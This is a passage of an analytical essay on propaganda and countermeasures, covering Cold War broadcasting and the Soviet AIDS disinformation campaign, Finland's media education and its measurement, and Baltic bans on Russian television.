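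West German television increased support for the East German regime. After adjustment for age, sex and parents' occupations, it raised belief in Marxism-Leninism, attachment to East Germany and approval of how the state used its power by 0.19 to 0.26 points. A simple comparison of viewers with non-viewers showed almost no difference, probably because discontented people were keener to watch, which hid the effect.

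Kern and Hainmueller conclude that East Germans watched West German television mainly for entertainment, and that a few hours of escape each evening made the queues and the indoctrination easier to bear. Watching it raised satisfaction with leisure by 0.4 points on a five-point scale. Another possible explanation is that news of Western crime and unemployment put East Germans off capitalism, but the evidence for it is weaker. Viewers felt only slightly less attached to West Germany, and the difference could have been due to chance.

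The comparison depends on Dresden being otherwise similar to the other districts. It resembled them in housing, consumer spending, pollution and much else, and had voted much like them in 1946, before television. East Germans also rarely moved house, so few could have left Dresden for a better signal. But a single district is a small control group, and an unrecorded local grievance could have produced the same result. People in Dresden also knew what the rest of the country was watching. If resentment at missing out made them less loyal, cutting off everyone might not have had the same effect.

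Later research found no evidence for the older view that West German television played an important role in mobilising the protests of 1989, according to the researchers' article on Good Authority, a political science website.

The results for Radio Liberty and West German television are compatible, because Radio Liberty offered mostly news and politics, while East Germans could choose quiz shows and films. The Soviet sociologists found that 69% of the foreign radio audience tuned in for music, so some of that listening may also have been escapism. Listeners could also hear a rival account without believing it. Eugeniusz Smolar told the 2004 conference that many Poles compared Radio Free Europe with their own government's propaganda and assumed the truth lay somewhere in between. That habit is sensible when both sides exaggerate, but when only one side is lying, it leads people to accept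 part of the lie.

### Blocking as censorship and as defence

The Soviet Union backed up jamming with intimidation and criminal penalties for spreading certain information. The United States relied on broadcasting and on exposing Soviet deception. The American government argued that everyone has a right to receive information "regardless of frontiers", in the words of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Soviet lawyers replied that a state may defend its airwaves against "radio aggression".

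In the Soviet case this defence protected a monopoly, since citizens had no free press in which to check either side. The argument itself is not absurd, and European democracies have used versions of it to ban Russian channels since 2014. American conduct was also open to criticism. VOA broadcast from Munich with a million-watt transmitter on a long-wave frequency that a 1948 conference had assigned to the Soviet Union, and Soviet officials complained that it was jamming Moscow. Pleikys cites records showing that the transmitter went off the air soon after the Soviet Union stopped jamming VOA, and returned when the Soviet jamming resumed.

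### The Active Measures Working Group

Soviet intelligence also put out propaganda under other people's names. These operations, which it called "active measures", included forgeries, planted press stories and front organisations (Abrams, *Beyond Propaganda*). An audience can't allow for a source's motives if it doesn't know the source. In 1981 the American government set up the Active Measures Working Group to tell audiences who was behind such material. The State Department chaired the group, and its members came from the CIA, the FBI and other agencies.

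The Wilson Center, a research institute in Washington, sums up the group's method as "Report-Analyze-Publicize". Embassies sent in suspicious documents and articles, specialists looked for signs of Soviet origin, and the government published what it could prove. Schoen and Lamb (2012), in *Deception, Disinformation, and Strategic Communications*, present the group as a rare success for a part-time committee drawn from several agencies. They credit it with exposing some covert operations and making others more politically damaging to the Soviet Union. Their study comes from the Pentagon's own university, and the political damage is hard to check without Soviet records.

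### The story that America made AIDS

In July 1983 *Patriot*, a pro-Soviet newspaper in New Delhi, printed an anonymous letter that it attributed to a well-known American scientist. The letter claimed that the Pentagon had created AIDS at Fort Detrick, an army laboratory in Maryland. Few people noticed. In October 1985 the Soviet weekly *Literaturnaya Gazeta* revived the claim and cited *Patriot*, so that a Soviet story appeared to have come from India.

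Jakob Segal, a retired East German biophysicist, then made a scientific case for the story. He argued that researchers at Fort Detrick had created HIV by splicing together two existing viruses and had tested it on prisoners. Copies of his paper circulated at a summit of non-aligned countries in Zimbabwe in 1986, and by the end of 1987 the story had appeared in about 80 countries. It was false, since HIV descends from a chimpanzee virus and was infecting people decades before anyone could splice genes.

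American embassies collected the articles and sent rebuttals to editors, and in August 1987 the State Department published a report that traced the campaign. American health officials also told their Soviet counterparts that the campaign endangered joint AIDS research, which the Soviet Union needed as its cases grew. In October, Gorbachev complained about the report to Secretary of State George Shultz in Moscow. Within days, two leading Soviet scientists disowned the story in the government newspaper *Izvestia*, and Soviet media largely dropped it. In 1992 Yevgeny Primakov, the head of Russian foreign intelligence, acknowledged that his service had taken part in the campaign.

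Gorbachev's complaint is the best evidence that exposure worked, because it shows that the report had reached him and bothered him. But it doesn't show that publicity would have been enough without the threat to medical cooperation. Gorbachev was also about to sign a missile treaty with Washington and had other reasons to remove a source of friction. And the Soviet press kept repeating another false story, that Americans were buying Latin American children for their organs.

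The effect of exposure on public belief is much less clear, since nobody surveyed the readers of those newspapers before and after the rebuttals. Many of them would never have seen a retraction in *Izvestia*. Long after Moscow dropped the story, surveys in the United States still found people, particularly black Americans, who believed that the government had made the virus. Black Americans had a reason for suspicion unrelated to the KGB, because for forty years, until 1972, government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had left hundreds of black men with syphilis untreated to study the disease.

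## Finland's media education and the institutions around it

Finland has the best-known national programme for teaching citizens to detect propaganda. The country has 5.6 million people and a 1,340-kilometre border with Russia. Its schools have taught some form of media education for about half a century. Officials and journalists often credit those lessons for disinformation's limited success there, but Finland's popular public broadcaster, free press and high level of trust could each have had the same effect.

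### What the schools teach

The first curriculum for Finland's comprehensive schools, in the 1970s, already mentioned the mass media, according to Fortune (2025). The Associated Press puts the start of media education in the 1990s, and an OECD case study dates the first media education curriculum to 2004. These dates probably refer to different things, from a passing mention to a detailed plan.

The current curriculum dates from 2014 and is built around "multiliteracy", the ability to understand, evaluate and analyse different kinds of sources. Finnish teachers are supposed to work multiliteracy into every subject, whereas Estonia has a compulsory media course. *Finland’s war on fake news starts in schools* (Desmarais, 2025) gives the example of a maths teacher explaining how an algorithm works, and describes how multiliteracy develops with age. Three-year-olds look up pictures and sounds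 they find funny. At seven or eight, children start to ask whether what they find online is reliable. At nine or ten, they put together small research projects and consider which points of view they have left out.

Kari Kivinen, a former Helsinki headmaster who helped shape the programme, recommends fairy tales for the youngest children. In The Guardian's *How Finland starts its fight against fake news in primary schools* (2020), he compares a fox who cheats other animals with sly words to "a certain kind of politician".

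Finnish teachers decide how to fit media education into their lessons and judge for themselves whether pupils have learned it. That freedom makes the programme hard to evaluate, because one class may spend weeks on media and another an afternoon. The Institute for Propaganda Analysis had the same problem when it counted a million pupils as "using its methods".

### A lesson at Tapanila

In December 2025 the Associated Press visited Ville Vanhanen's fourth-grade class at Tapanila Primary School, north of Helsinki. The pupils had to decide whether each item they were shown was fact or fiction, which Ilo Lindgren, aged ten, called "a little bit hard."

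The class had worked up to this over several years, starting with headlines and short texts. In another recent lesson, Vanhanen had asked the pupils for five things to check before trusting online news. They had since moved on to recognising pictures and videos made by AI.

A pupil who doubts everything will get the true items wrong on a quiz that mixes true and false ones. Pupils who write their own checklist also have more to do than those who memorise the seven propaganda devices. But the children knew they were taking a test, and the videos they watch at home don't come with a "Fact or Fiction?" heading.

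### Libraries, fact-checkers and officials

About 100 organisations promote media literacy in Finland, and many supply material to schools. One is Faktabaari, a non-profit fact-checking group founded in 2014. Its teaching guide, which draws on work at Stanford University, teaches pupils to ask who is behind a piece of information, what the evidence is and what other sources say. In 2024 the newspaper *Helsingin Sanomat* helped produce an "ABC Book of Media Literacy", which went to every 15-year-old starting upper secondary school.

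Older people never had these lessons, so public libraries teach them to spot deepfakes and automated social media accounts, according to Monocle. The government also brought in American specialists in 2016 to advise officials on recognising and answering disinformation.

These efforts fall under a national media education policy. The education ministry published the first version in 2013 and a second in 2019, which called for media education to be comprehensive, high-quality and consistent across the country (Finland Toolbox, 2023). In January 2026 the ministry sent a draft of the third version, *Ehdotus kansallisiksi mediakasvatuslinjauksiksi* (Opetus- ja kulttuuriministeriö, 2026), for comment to hundreds of bodies, including most municipalities, the defence ministry and the military's general staff. The government's 2025 security strategy treats critical media literacy as part of the population's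 ability to withstand a crisis.

The draft drew more than 100 replies. OAJ (2026), the teachers' union, supported it and welcomed its emphasis on teachers' skills. Mediakasvatusseura (2026), a media education society, called it ambitious but said that carrying it out would require better conditions. Suomen kulttuuriperintökasvatuksen seura (2026), a cultural heritage education society, found it realistic about how far resources had been run down. SLL (2026), the upper secondary students' union, pointed out that the draft promised to strengthen media literacy in teaching without saying whether the ministry would change the curriculum. These organisations want more media education, so their complaints about resources are predictable, but their replies suggest that the programme is less secure than its reputation abroad implies.

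### Lessons about AI

In 2025, a teacher of children under six suggested that the class write a story with an AI system. The children chose horror, made up the plot and characters, and watched the teacher type their ideas into a prompt. They were surprised when the system produced the story and illustrations. Such an exercise can show children that a machine can produce a convincing text or picture of something that never happened.

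The advice for older pupils is less reliable. Nina Penttinen of the Finnish National Agency for Education told Desmarais that a strong emotional reaction can be a sign of a fake. But a true report of a bombing also provokes one, so children who follow this rule could come to doubt real news. Leo Pekkala, then deputy director of KAVI, the state institute that coordinated media education, conceded that deepfakes are "very, very difficult to separate from real material". He recommends checking another source, which doesn't require spotting flaws in the picture.

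The government issued AI guidelines for schools in 2025, but schools may ignore them because they are not part of the curriculum. Work on a new curriculum had not begun in August 2025, but by November 2026 it was being rushed. Niemelä (2026) reports in *Jättimäistä opetussuunnitelmaa tehdään kiireellä* that the draft was due within a couple of months and new textbooks within a year and a half.

Other projects focus on AI literacy. Telecompaper's *Elisa and Nokia support scheme to teach Finnish pupils AI literacy* describes a course open to up to 19,000 twelve-year-olds in its first year. Generation AI, a university research programme that develops school materials, won a European Union award in June 2026 (University of Eastern Finland, *Europe’s best AI literacy initiative for education comes from Finland*).

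In a survey that September, 78% of 11- to 17-year-olds said they used AI, and more than half of the respondents had learned about it by trying it out (Xinhua, *Widespread AI use among Finnish youth raises safety, literacy concerns*, 2026). Many said that school had given them little guidance on its risks. About a third said they found AI-made images and videos hard to recognise, but such self-ratings are a poor guide to how well pupils would do in a test.

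### What the Media Literacy Index measures

Finland's reputation rests largely on the Media Literacy Index, which ranks 41 European countries by their potential to resist disinformation. Finland came first in every edition from 2017 to 2023 and second in Open Society Institute – Sofia's *The Media Literacy Index 2026* (2026).

The index is a weighted average of statistics, each converted to a scale from 0 to 100. None of them measures media education, whether by hours taught, teachers trained or people's ability to recognise a false story. The last column below shows each of Finland's scores multiplied by its weight.

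| Component | Weight | Finland's score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press freedom, from two international ratings | 40% | 73 and 73 | 29.2 |
| Reading at age 15, from the OECD's PISA tests | 30% | 64 | 19.2 |
| Maths and science at age 15, from PISA | 10% | 61 and 69 | 6.5 |
| Trust in other people | 10% | 89 | 8.9 |
| Enrolment in higher education, and online political participation | 10% | 73 and 65 | 6.9 |
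| Total | 100% | | 70.7 |

If Finland abolished media education, its score would not change until reading skills, trust or press freedom changed. A country with excellent media lessons and a censored press would rank low.

Denmark, Finland, Ireland and the Netherlands all have 71 points in the 2026 edition, so Denmark's first place is not meaningful. Recalculating the totals from the published component scores, which are rounded to whole numbers, puts Ireland first and Denmark fourth, half a point apart.

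In its report, the Open Society Institute – Sofia acknowledges that the index measures "if not media literacy itself, then predictors of media literacy". Yet the report also presents Finland's kindergarten lessons as the "best-case scenario" and implies that they produced the country's results. Finland Toolbox, which supplies material for promoting the country abroad, cites the ranking in its account of Finnish media education. The ranking therefore seems to confirm that the lessons work, although the index does not include them.

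### Tests of what people can do

The best direct comparison between countries is Truth Quest, an OECD online game described in *The OECD Truth Quest Survey* (Lesher, Pawelec and Fogarassy, 2024). In January and February 2024, 40,765 adults in 21 countries each marked 28 claims, laid out like social media posts, as true or false. Finland had the highest score on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

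| Claims | Finland | Average of 21 countries |
|---|---|---|
| All | 66% | 60% |
| True | 56% | 56% |
| Deliberate falsehoods | 74% | 64% |
| Satire | 82% | 71% |
| True facts used misleadingly | 65% | 56% |
| International affairs | 63% | 59% |

Finns were better than average at recognising false claims and about average at recognising true ones, 44% of which they called false. They therefore have better discernment. If they had only the general suspicion that course B produced in the first section, they would have done worse than average on true claims.

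The overall score appears to give equal weight to six types of claim, five of them false. If so, Finns rejected about 68% of the false claims, compared with 61% on average. They therefore accepted about 32% of false claims, compared with 39% elsewhere, or about 18% fewer. Even if media lessons caused the whole difference and accepting a claim were the same as being persuaded by it, training the whole population would prevent only about 18% of persuasion, while the block in the first section's worked example prevented 30%.

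The game is also a limited test of how well people detect propaganda. Its designers left out claims about Covid-19 and Russia's war in Ukraine because these were widely known or might be controversial. They included a propaganda category, but the published figures suggest that Finns scored only a few points above average on propaganda and falsehoods spread in good faith combined. Finland's score on true claims written by AI was among the lowest.

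Truth Quest and the index also rank other countries differently. Switzerland is eighth of 41 in the index, but Swissinfo reports that it finished ahead of only Colombia and Brazil in Truth Quest. Britain is tenth in the index but was among the top three in the game. Press freedom and good schools evidently don't guarantee that people can tell a true post from a false one.

Few of the Finns in the survey had studied under the multiliteracy curriculum. Schools introduced it in the first six years in August 2016 and extended it to one more year group each autumn, so it missed everyone born before 2004, and only adults aged about 20 or under had been taught under it. Older Finns may have benefited from earlier media education, but the current lessons, which foreign reporters visit, cannot explain their scores.

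Finland's average reading score in PISA fell from 546 in 2000 to 520 in 2018 and 490 in 2022. In the International Computer and Information Literacy Study, which includes tasks on judging online information, Finnish eighth-graders' average score fell from 531 in 2018 to 507 in 2023, though it was still above the international average. Reading scores had started to fall before the new curriculum, and the pandemic closed schools after 2018, so these figures don't show that multiliteracy teaching failed, but they make it hard to argue that it has raised the general skills needed to judge a source.

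Controlled studies of Finnish media education are rare and test particular lessons. *Teaching sourcing during online inquiry* (Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2023) compared upper secondary students who had lessons on checking online sources with others who did not. Students with the weakest initial skills gained the most. The study is useful evidence that a well-designed unit can work in a Finnish classroom, but it provides little evidence about the ordinary lessons that teachers devise themselves. No controlled study has tested the national programme, which reached the whole country and so left no comparison group.

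### Other explanations

*Resilience to Online Disinformation* (Humprecht, Esser and Van Aelst, 2020) offers an account of national resilience that leaves out media education altogether. It compares 18 Western democracies on seven conditions:

- political polarisation;
- populist communication;
- trust in the news;
- the strength of public broadcasting;
- how far people share the same news sources;
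- the size of the advertising market, since a large one rewards people who invent stories for clicks; and
- the use of social media for news.

Finland falls in the most resilient group, with the other Nordic countries and much of western Europe. The polarised countries of southern Europe form a second group, and the United States is in a group of its own. Humprecht and colleagues chose the conditions they used to sort countries because theory and earlier research suggested that they matter. The sorting shows which countries resemble each other, but doesn't measure how much each condition contributes to resilience.

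Good evidence supports public broadcasting in Finland. Yle, the public broadcaster, reaches 94% of Finns every week. In Truth Quest, half of Finns said they trusted public media a lot, compared with 11% of Poles. Finns who come across a strange story can check it against a source that most of the country uses and believes. Soviet listening to foreign radio fell in 1986, when domestic media became livelier, which suggests that good domestic news coverage can also reduce the audience for propaganda from abroad.

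News habits may matter as well. Truth Quest scores were lower in countries where more people often got their news from social media. Social media could make people worse at judging what is true, or people who are already worse at it could prefer social media.

Finland's press also regulates itself through the Council for Mass Media, which publishers and journalists set up in 1968. The council hears complaints from the public, and a member outlet that breaks the rules has to publish its decision. This gives readers some reason to trust the established press, but the council has no power over a site that refuses to join.

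Finland has used criminal law against sites such as MV-lehti, an anti-immigrant website that attacked refugees and journalists, including Jessikka Aro, who had investigated pro-Russian trolls. In October 2018 a Helsinki court sentenced its founder, Ilja Janitskin, to 22 months in prison for offences that included aggravated defamation and incitement against an ethnic group. The case may have deterred imitators, but it cannot explain Finland's earlier resilience, since the country already topped the index in 2017.

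Trust between people is high in Finland, where the index records that 68% of people trust others, compared with 17% in Bulgaria. Low inequality is often part of the same explanation, because people who feel fairly treated have less reason to believe that the authorities are lying to them. Truth Quest gives this only slight support. In most countries the poorest respondents did worst, but across all countries the difference between income groups was very small.

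The Finnish language may also help protect the country from foreign propaganda. About five million people speak Finnish, and it is unrelated to Russian or English. A foreign propagandist has to pay for translation to reach a small audience, and clumsy Finnish reveals that the text is foreign. If language has been the main protection, it should be weakening now that AI systems can write fluent Finnish at almost no cost. If foreign propaganda began to reach more people while schools and broadcasters stayed the same, that would be evidence for this explanation.

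All these accounts assume that Finland is unusually resilient. As evidence, Pekkala says Covid-19 conspiracy theories never spread widely there because Finns found them absurd. He may be right, but he worked for the institute that ran the programme, and his impression doesn't show whether Finns rejected the theories or never came across them.

### The case for the lessons

Defenders of the programme can reply that education helps to create trust and strong institutions, so it is a mistake to set it against them. Cupore (2026), a cultural policy research centre, told the ministry that media literacy matters especially for democracy and trust. People who learned at school how reporters check a story may be more willing to pay for a newspaper, support public money for Yle and vote against politicians who lie. If the lessons work partly by raising trust, a study that compares only countries with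 equal levels of trust would leave out much of their effect.

Critics of the Institute for Propaganda Analysis feared that teaching children to analyse the news would make them cynical about all of it. After decades of such teaching, Finns still trust their public media more than most people do and are about average at recognising true claims.

The argument is weaker for media lessons than for schooling in general. A good comprehensive school teaches children to read, brings rich and poor together and gives them a reason to think well of public institutions, even without lessons on fake news. Denmark and Norway have slightly higher trust than Finland, though neither has a media education programme as well known. Cause and effect may also run the other way, since a country has to trust its teachers before it lets them decide what to teach about politics and the press.

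### How to separate the explanations

The staggered start of the 2014 curriculum provides one way to test whether the lessons work. Finns born in 2004 had four years under it and those born in 2003 had none, but both grew up with the same broadcaster, the same language and nearly the same level of trust. Researchers could give both groups a test like Truth Quest and, to allow for age, compare the difference in their scores with the difference between Swedes born in the same two years. If the younger Finns did clearly better than the Swedish comparison would predict, that would be evidence for the lessons. If they didn't, the lessons might still work, because many teachers already covered the subject and the new curriculum may have changed little in practice.

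Finland's Swedish-speaking minority could help isolate the effect of language. Its children follow the same national curriculum, but they can read everything published in Sweden, so a small language protects them less. If they resist false claims as well as their Finnish-speaking neighbours, language can't be the main explanation for that resistance. Truth Quest could not test this because it ran only in Finnish in Finland, and it did not cover Sweden, Denmark or Estonia.

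The strongest evidence would come from a trial when the next curriculum is introduced. The government could train teachers in randomly chosen municipalities a year or two before the others, then test how well pupils in both groups judge true and false items. This would measure what the lessons add in a country that already has Yle and high trust. The trial would be too short to show whether fifty years of teaching helped build that trust.

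## Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania: courses, Russian-language broadcasting and television bans

Much of the population in Estonia and Latvia could understand Russian state television without translation, whereas Finland's language may help to keep foreign propaganda out. Hiršs (2025), in *Russian speakers in Latvia*, reports that 34.6% of people in Latvia spoke Russian at home in 2023. Russian speakers make up nearly 30% of Estonia's population. Many Russian-speaking families moved to the two countries from other parts of the Soviet Union during the occupation, which ended in 1991. Lithuania has a much smaller Russian-speaking minority.

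After independence, no Estonian broadcaster created a national channel for Russian speakers, so cable companies met the demand by relaying channels from Russia. *Day after* (Jõesaar, 2017) shows that by 2014 Estonian and Russian speakers were watching separate sets of channels. In Latvia, 71% of Russian speakers used Russian outlets that the country later banned.

Much of the appeal was entertainment. First Baltic Channel (PBK), which based its schedule on Russia's Channel One, offered talent shows, films and crime dramas as well as news. Latvia's public broadcaster could not compete. In the first half of 2016, its two television channels reached 35.1% of non-Latvians in an average week but took up only 3.1% of their viewing time, according to survey figures in The Baltic Course.

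### Lessons and volunteers

Estonia teaches upper secondary pupils about propaganda in a separate course. According to *Estonia's Media Literacy Report* (Klesment, 2025), the 35-hour course, "Media and manipulation", became compulsory in 2011 and covers the techniques of information manipulation. EDMO, a European network of fact-checkers and researchers, dates a compulsory course called "Media and Influencing" to 2024. These are probably two translations of the same Estonian title, and the later date may refer to a revised curriculum.

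Russian-language schools, whose pupils' families watched the most Russian television, did not have to teach the course until September 2023. That was twelve years after Estonian-language schools and about 18 months after Estonia began blocking the channels. Hardly any Russian speakers over about 22 can have taken it as a compulsory subject. Adults have to find lessons elsewhere, such as in a National Library programme for people who don't speak Estonian. Klesment reports that libraries and museums find it hard to engage these communities.

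Estonia has good records of how much teaching takes place. One University of Tartu project has given workshops to more than 14,200 rural children, and 42% of schools have a newspaper, radio station or similar activity. These figures don't show whether pupils have become better at recognising propaganda. The national plan for 2024–2026 includes a model for assessing people's competence, so officials were still working out how to measure it more than a decade after the course began. The European Commission's *Media literacy and safe use of new media* notes that nobody had yet done an evidence-based evaluation of a related Estonian digital skills programme.

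In Latvia, the investigative newsroom Re:Baltica and the Baltic Centre for Media Excellence, which trains journalists, take part in a regional anti-disinformation project led by the University of Tartu.

Lithuania is better known for its "elves", volunteers named for their fight against internet trolls. Since 2014 they have searched social media for fake accounts and false stories, reported them to the platforms and posted rebuttals. Reporting an account can protect readers who have had no training, but only if the platform acts. Debunk.org, a Lithuanian organisation that analyses disinformation, also teaches schoolchildren and older people to judge what they hear. In May 2022 it and the public broadcaster LRT identified more than 100 Facebook groups spreading Kremlin propaganda about the war in Ukraine. Blocking the groups achieved little because copies kept appearing, according to *Changing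 channels*, a comparison of the bans across several countries by the Russian investigative outlet The Insider.

### Suspensions of single channels

Lithuania suspended PBK's programmes in 2013. In March 2014 its regulator acted against NTV Mir Lithuania over a film about January 1991, when Soviet troops attacked civilians in Vilnius. On 2 April it suspended programmes on RTR Planeta for three months because a news show had justified Russia's military intervention in Ukraine. Latvia made a similar decision the next day.

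*Retransmission of programmes of Russian-language Channels "RTR Planeta" and "NTV Mir Lithuania"* (Kruopstaite, 2014) puts the combined audience share of the three channels in Lithuania at about 13%. Cable companies obeyed the orders, but Viasat's satellite customers could still watch the channels because the company held an Estonian licence and argued that the Lithuanian regulator had no authority over it.

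In April 2015 Lithuania took the whole of RTR Planeta off the air for three months. The regulator's chairman called this the first decision of its kind in the European Union's history (Euronews' *Russian state-owned RTR taken off air in Lithuania* (2015)). That December the regulator tried a milder measure, allowing cable companies to offer the channel only in paid packages, without discounts or subsidies, for a year (The Baltic Times' *RTR Planeta moves to pay-to-view in Lithuania* (2015)). In 2019 the EU's highest court accepted a similar order against NTV Mir Lithuania because the order did not stop the channel's retransmission (Law and Pluralism).

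These measures had a mixed effect on audiences. The Lithuania Tribune's *Audience of news on Russian TV channels down by 1/3 in Lithuania* reports a fall of about a third between the end of 2015 and December 2016, but some people may have stopped watching because their opinion of Russia had worsened, as Lithuanians' opinion generally had since 2014. The political analyst Sigita Struberga told The Insider that many viewers in Latvia switched to other channels that the Kremlin supported. When BTV, a commercial channel in Lithuania, cut its own Russian content, a spokesman for its owner said the audience was likewise moving to relayed Russian channels (LRT's *Russian TV content down in Lithuania 'due to geopolitical reasons'* (2020)).

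Latvia gradually closed off these alternatives by widening the grounds for a ban. In 2014 its regulator had cited particular news programmes as grounds. In November 2019 it banned nine channels because their co-owner, the banker Yury Kovalchuk, was under EU sanctions (The Moscow Times, *Latvia Bans 9 Russian TV Stations Over Ties to Sanctioned Billionaire*, 2019). In the first half of 2021 it banned the four most popular Russian-language channels, including PBK.

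### An Estonian channel in Russian

Until 2022 Estonia relied more on competition. On 28 September 2015 its public broadcaster, ERR, launched ETV+, a Russian-language channel about life in Estonia, with a budget of about €4 million a year (The Moscow Times (2015)). Most of its programmes were entertainment and lifestyle shows, but it also carried news and discussion.

ETV+ attracted 294,000 viewers in its first week, but 217,000 of them were ethnic Estonians, according to Index on Censorship. In May 2021 its share of the national audience was 2%. A year later, after Estonia had blocked Russian channels, the share reached a record 3.1% (ERR News' *ERR's Russian channel ETV+ breaks ratings record* (2022)). Even if all ETV+ viewers had been Russian speakers, and Russian speakers watched as much television as everyone else, the channel would have had only about a tenth of their viewing time.

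The timing suggests that ETV+ did better once its competitors had gone. Freedom House, an American organisation that monitors political rights, attributes the record partly to the bans and reports that Russian speakers had come to trust the public broadcaster more. The war may also have increased demand for news. Extra money paid for new programmes, and in 2022 the government gave ERR €1.4 million and four private companies €1.3 million for Russian-language content. Estonia also offered residence permits to persecuted journalists, and its newsrooms hired many who had left Russia.

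Ekaterina Taklaja, chief editor of ETV+, said that early in the war ethnic Estonians complained the channel was too soft on Vladimir Putin, while Russian speakers disliked how its guests talked about him.

Latvia had tried to compete on a smaller scale, with a €700,000 Russian-language programming initiative in 2014. PBK said it had felt "no impact" from the public broadcaster's efforts (The Moscow Times (2015)).

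### Who kept watching after 2022

Estonia banned several Russian channels on 25 February 2022, the day after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and has since blocked 50 Russian and Belarusian channels and 307 websites. Lithuania suspended six state-controlled channels and 32 programmes controlled by Gazprom Media, according to Georgetown Security Studies Review. The next section covers the EU's own sanctions on Russian broadcasters.

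Of the three countries, Latvia went furthest in restricting Russian television. In March it banned 18 Gazprom Media channels, including a comedy channel and a music channel, and blocked 71 websites. It also introduced fines of up to €700 for people who watch television through illegal systems (Andersone and Strauta, *Restrictions on harmful or illegal content and Russian propaganda channels*, 2022). CEETV's *All Russia-based TV channels banned in Latvia* (2022) reports that in June Latvia banned the remaining 80 channels registered in Russia until that country stops the war and returns Crimea. Because this ban was based on where a channel was registered, the regulator no longer had to find fault with a particular programme.

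Surveys in all three countries found that the audience for Russian television had fallen greatly. The Estonian figures below come from ERR News' *Survey*, and the latest Lithuanian figure comes from Baltic News' *Most Lithuanians don't miss Russian TV programs*.

| Country and measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia: non-Estonians who named Russian state channels among their three main sources | 37% (late February 2022) | 19% (late March 2022) |
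| Latvia: Russian speakers who used the banned outlets | 71% | 14% (autumn 2023) |
| Lithuania: people who watched Russian television | 48% | 24% (2023), 14% (May 2024) |

If these answers are accurate, the audience fell to about 20% of its former size in Latvia and 29% in Lithuania, both below the 40% assumed in the first section's worked example. But some people may not have wanted to admit watching banned channels, particularly in Latvia, where viewers could be fined. Spektr's *Black box* reports a survey in which almost a third of Latvia's Russian speakers hid their views. Those who kept watching may also have been the most persuadable.

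In Latvia, most people who still used banned media did so through YouTube. In Lithuania, almost half of the remaining viewers said they watched on a television set, 34% used specialised websites, 27.7% used social media and 14.7% used satellite. Asked in the same survey where they got news from Russian-language channels, 64.3% named YouTube and 26.8% Telegram. Some named Current Time, which the United States funds, and Dozhd, an independent Russian channel, so not everything they watched was Kremlin propaganda. Estonians can also use a virtual private network, which disguises a computer's location, and those near the border can pick up Russian broadcasts with an ordinary aerial.

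Lithuania's regulator found that banned channels were still spreading online and introduced a new way to block them in 2023 (Radio and Television Commission of Lithuania, *2023 Annual Report*). That September it ordered 53 internet addresses blocked. In the 2024 survey, four out of five Lithuanians said they did not miss the banned channels.

People who gave up Russian television did not necessarily turn to national news. Hiršs reports that use of local television and news websites did not increase in Latvia after the bans. In an Estonian government survey of September 2025, half of non-Estonians named social media as a key source, 46% named Estonian news portals, and 14% still named Russian television or portals. Non-Estonians on social media were more likely than Estonians to follow bloggers, influencers and independent journalists instead of official news accounts. Some of those bloggers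 may repeat Kremlin claims, but the survey did not measure how many people see such claims.

### The effect of the war

The Insider concludes that the war was the main reason for the change in Latvian opinion, and that the bans played a smaller part. The dates support this. The share of people in Latvia with a favourable view of Russia fell from 48% in 2021 to 20% a year later. If the 2021 survey took place in the second half of that year, almost half the population still viewed Russia favourably after its four most popular channels had gone off the air. Other Russian channels were still available, though, so these figures can't show what effect a complete ban would have had.

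In Estonian polls, confidence in Russian coverage of the war among non-Estonians fell from 34% to 27% in the first half of March 2022 and then hardly changed. The share naming Russian channels as a main source fell from 37% to 32% over the same period, then to 19% by the end of the month. If people had lost confidence because they could no longer watch, confidence should have fallen most in the second half of the month. The later drop in use may partly reflect a change in the poll, which had begun to list Russian news portals as a separate answer.

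By February 2023, trust among Estonia's minorities in Kremlin-controlled coverage of the war had fallen further, to 20%. Views of the war remained divided in September 2025, when 53% of non-Estonians condemned Russia's military action, compared with 94% of Estonians. Support for NATO membership among non-Estonians had risen substantially since early 2022, to 50%.

In Latvia, Hiršs finds that Russian speakers' attitudes to the invasion did not significantly improve after the bans. Struberga sees a little progress, mainly among younger people. This progress is hard to credit to the bans, because young people had watched the least television. Neatkarīgā's *The habit of watching Russian TV is as stable as the Kremlin*, which covers a survey from before the main bans, reports that they hardly watched television at all.

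The bans might still have stopped opinions from getting worse. Without them, hundreds of thousands of people might have watched Russia's wartime coverage every night. Researchers could estimate that benefit with the method Wang applied to Father Coughlin's broadcasts, by comparing Estonian towns where an aerial still picks up Russian television with similar towns where hills or distance block the signal.

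### Latvia closes its own Russian-language service

Estonia paid for more broadcasting in Russian, but in September 2023 Latvia's parliament adopted a national security concept under which public media would stop broadcasting in the language. The culture minister who proposed this, Nauris Puntulis of the nationalist National Alliance, called it "purely my own and my bureau's decision". Hiršs cites that remark as evidence that the policy came from one party's ideology rather than from an assessment by security experts.

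Latvian Radio 4, the public Russian-language station, closed on 1 January 2026, and public television also stopped broadcasting in Russian. The public broadcaster, LSM, continued to publish in Russian on its website and social media. In March the Constitutional Court ruled that the law could not oblige public media to produce content in minority languages, including Russian. But it held that public media had a duty to inform minorities about essential matters, because an informed public was part of national security (The Baltic Times' *Regulation on public media content in minority languages is unconstitutional*). According to BB.LV's *Self-Sufficient Language* (2026), the court applied this duty to Russian speakers too, even though it considered their language "self-sufficient" in the Latvian media.

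The prime minister, Evika Siliņa, wanted the new rules to let public media reach audiences when national security and social cohesion required it (BB.LV's *Siliņa* (2026)). On 1 October 2026 parliament voted by 55 to 24 for a narrower law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027. The law makes exceptions for an emergency, a state of emergency, and targeted work to debunk false information that threatens democracy and the Latvian state, but it makes none for social cohesion (Meduza's *Latvia bans its public broadcaster from producing regular Russian-language content* (2026)).

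When a new law ends LSM's regular Russian-language output in January 2027, the Latvian public broadcaster will have to lay off staff and stop regular news on its most-subscribed YouTube channel (Daily Baltic's *LSM to end Russian-language output from January 2027* (2026)). Most Russian speakers who admitted using banned media found it on YouTube, so the law will remove regular public news in Russian from a platform where Kremlin material is still available. LSM may return there in an emergency, but by then many of its viewers may have found other sources.

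### Alienation and the governments' answer

Critics argue that these policies alienate the people they are supposed to protect and so help the Kremlin. In a 2023 survey, 63% of Latvia's Russian speakers thought Latvians' attitudes towards them had worsened since the invasion. Hiršs writes that many of them regard the television bans as censorship and proof that Latvia is not democratic. *Ierobežoti kanāli un stabila auditorija* (2025), which draws on discussions with Russian speakers across Latvia, also reports growing distrust of the media and journalists. In Estonia, President Alar Karis has criticised the government for alienating Russian speakers (BB.LV, *The Closure of Russian-Language Broadcasting*, 2026).

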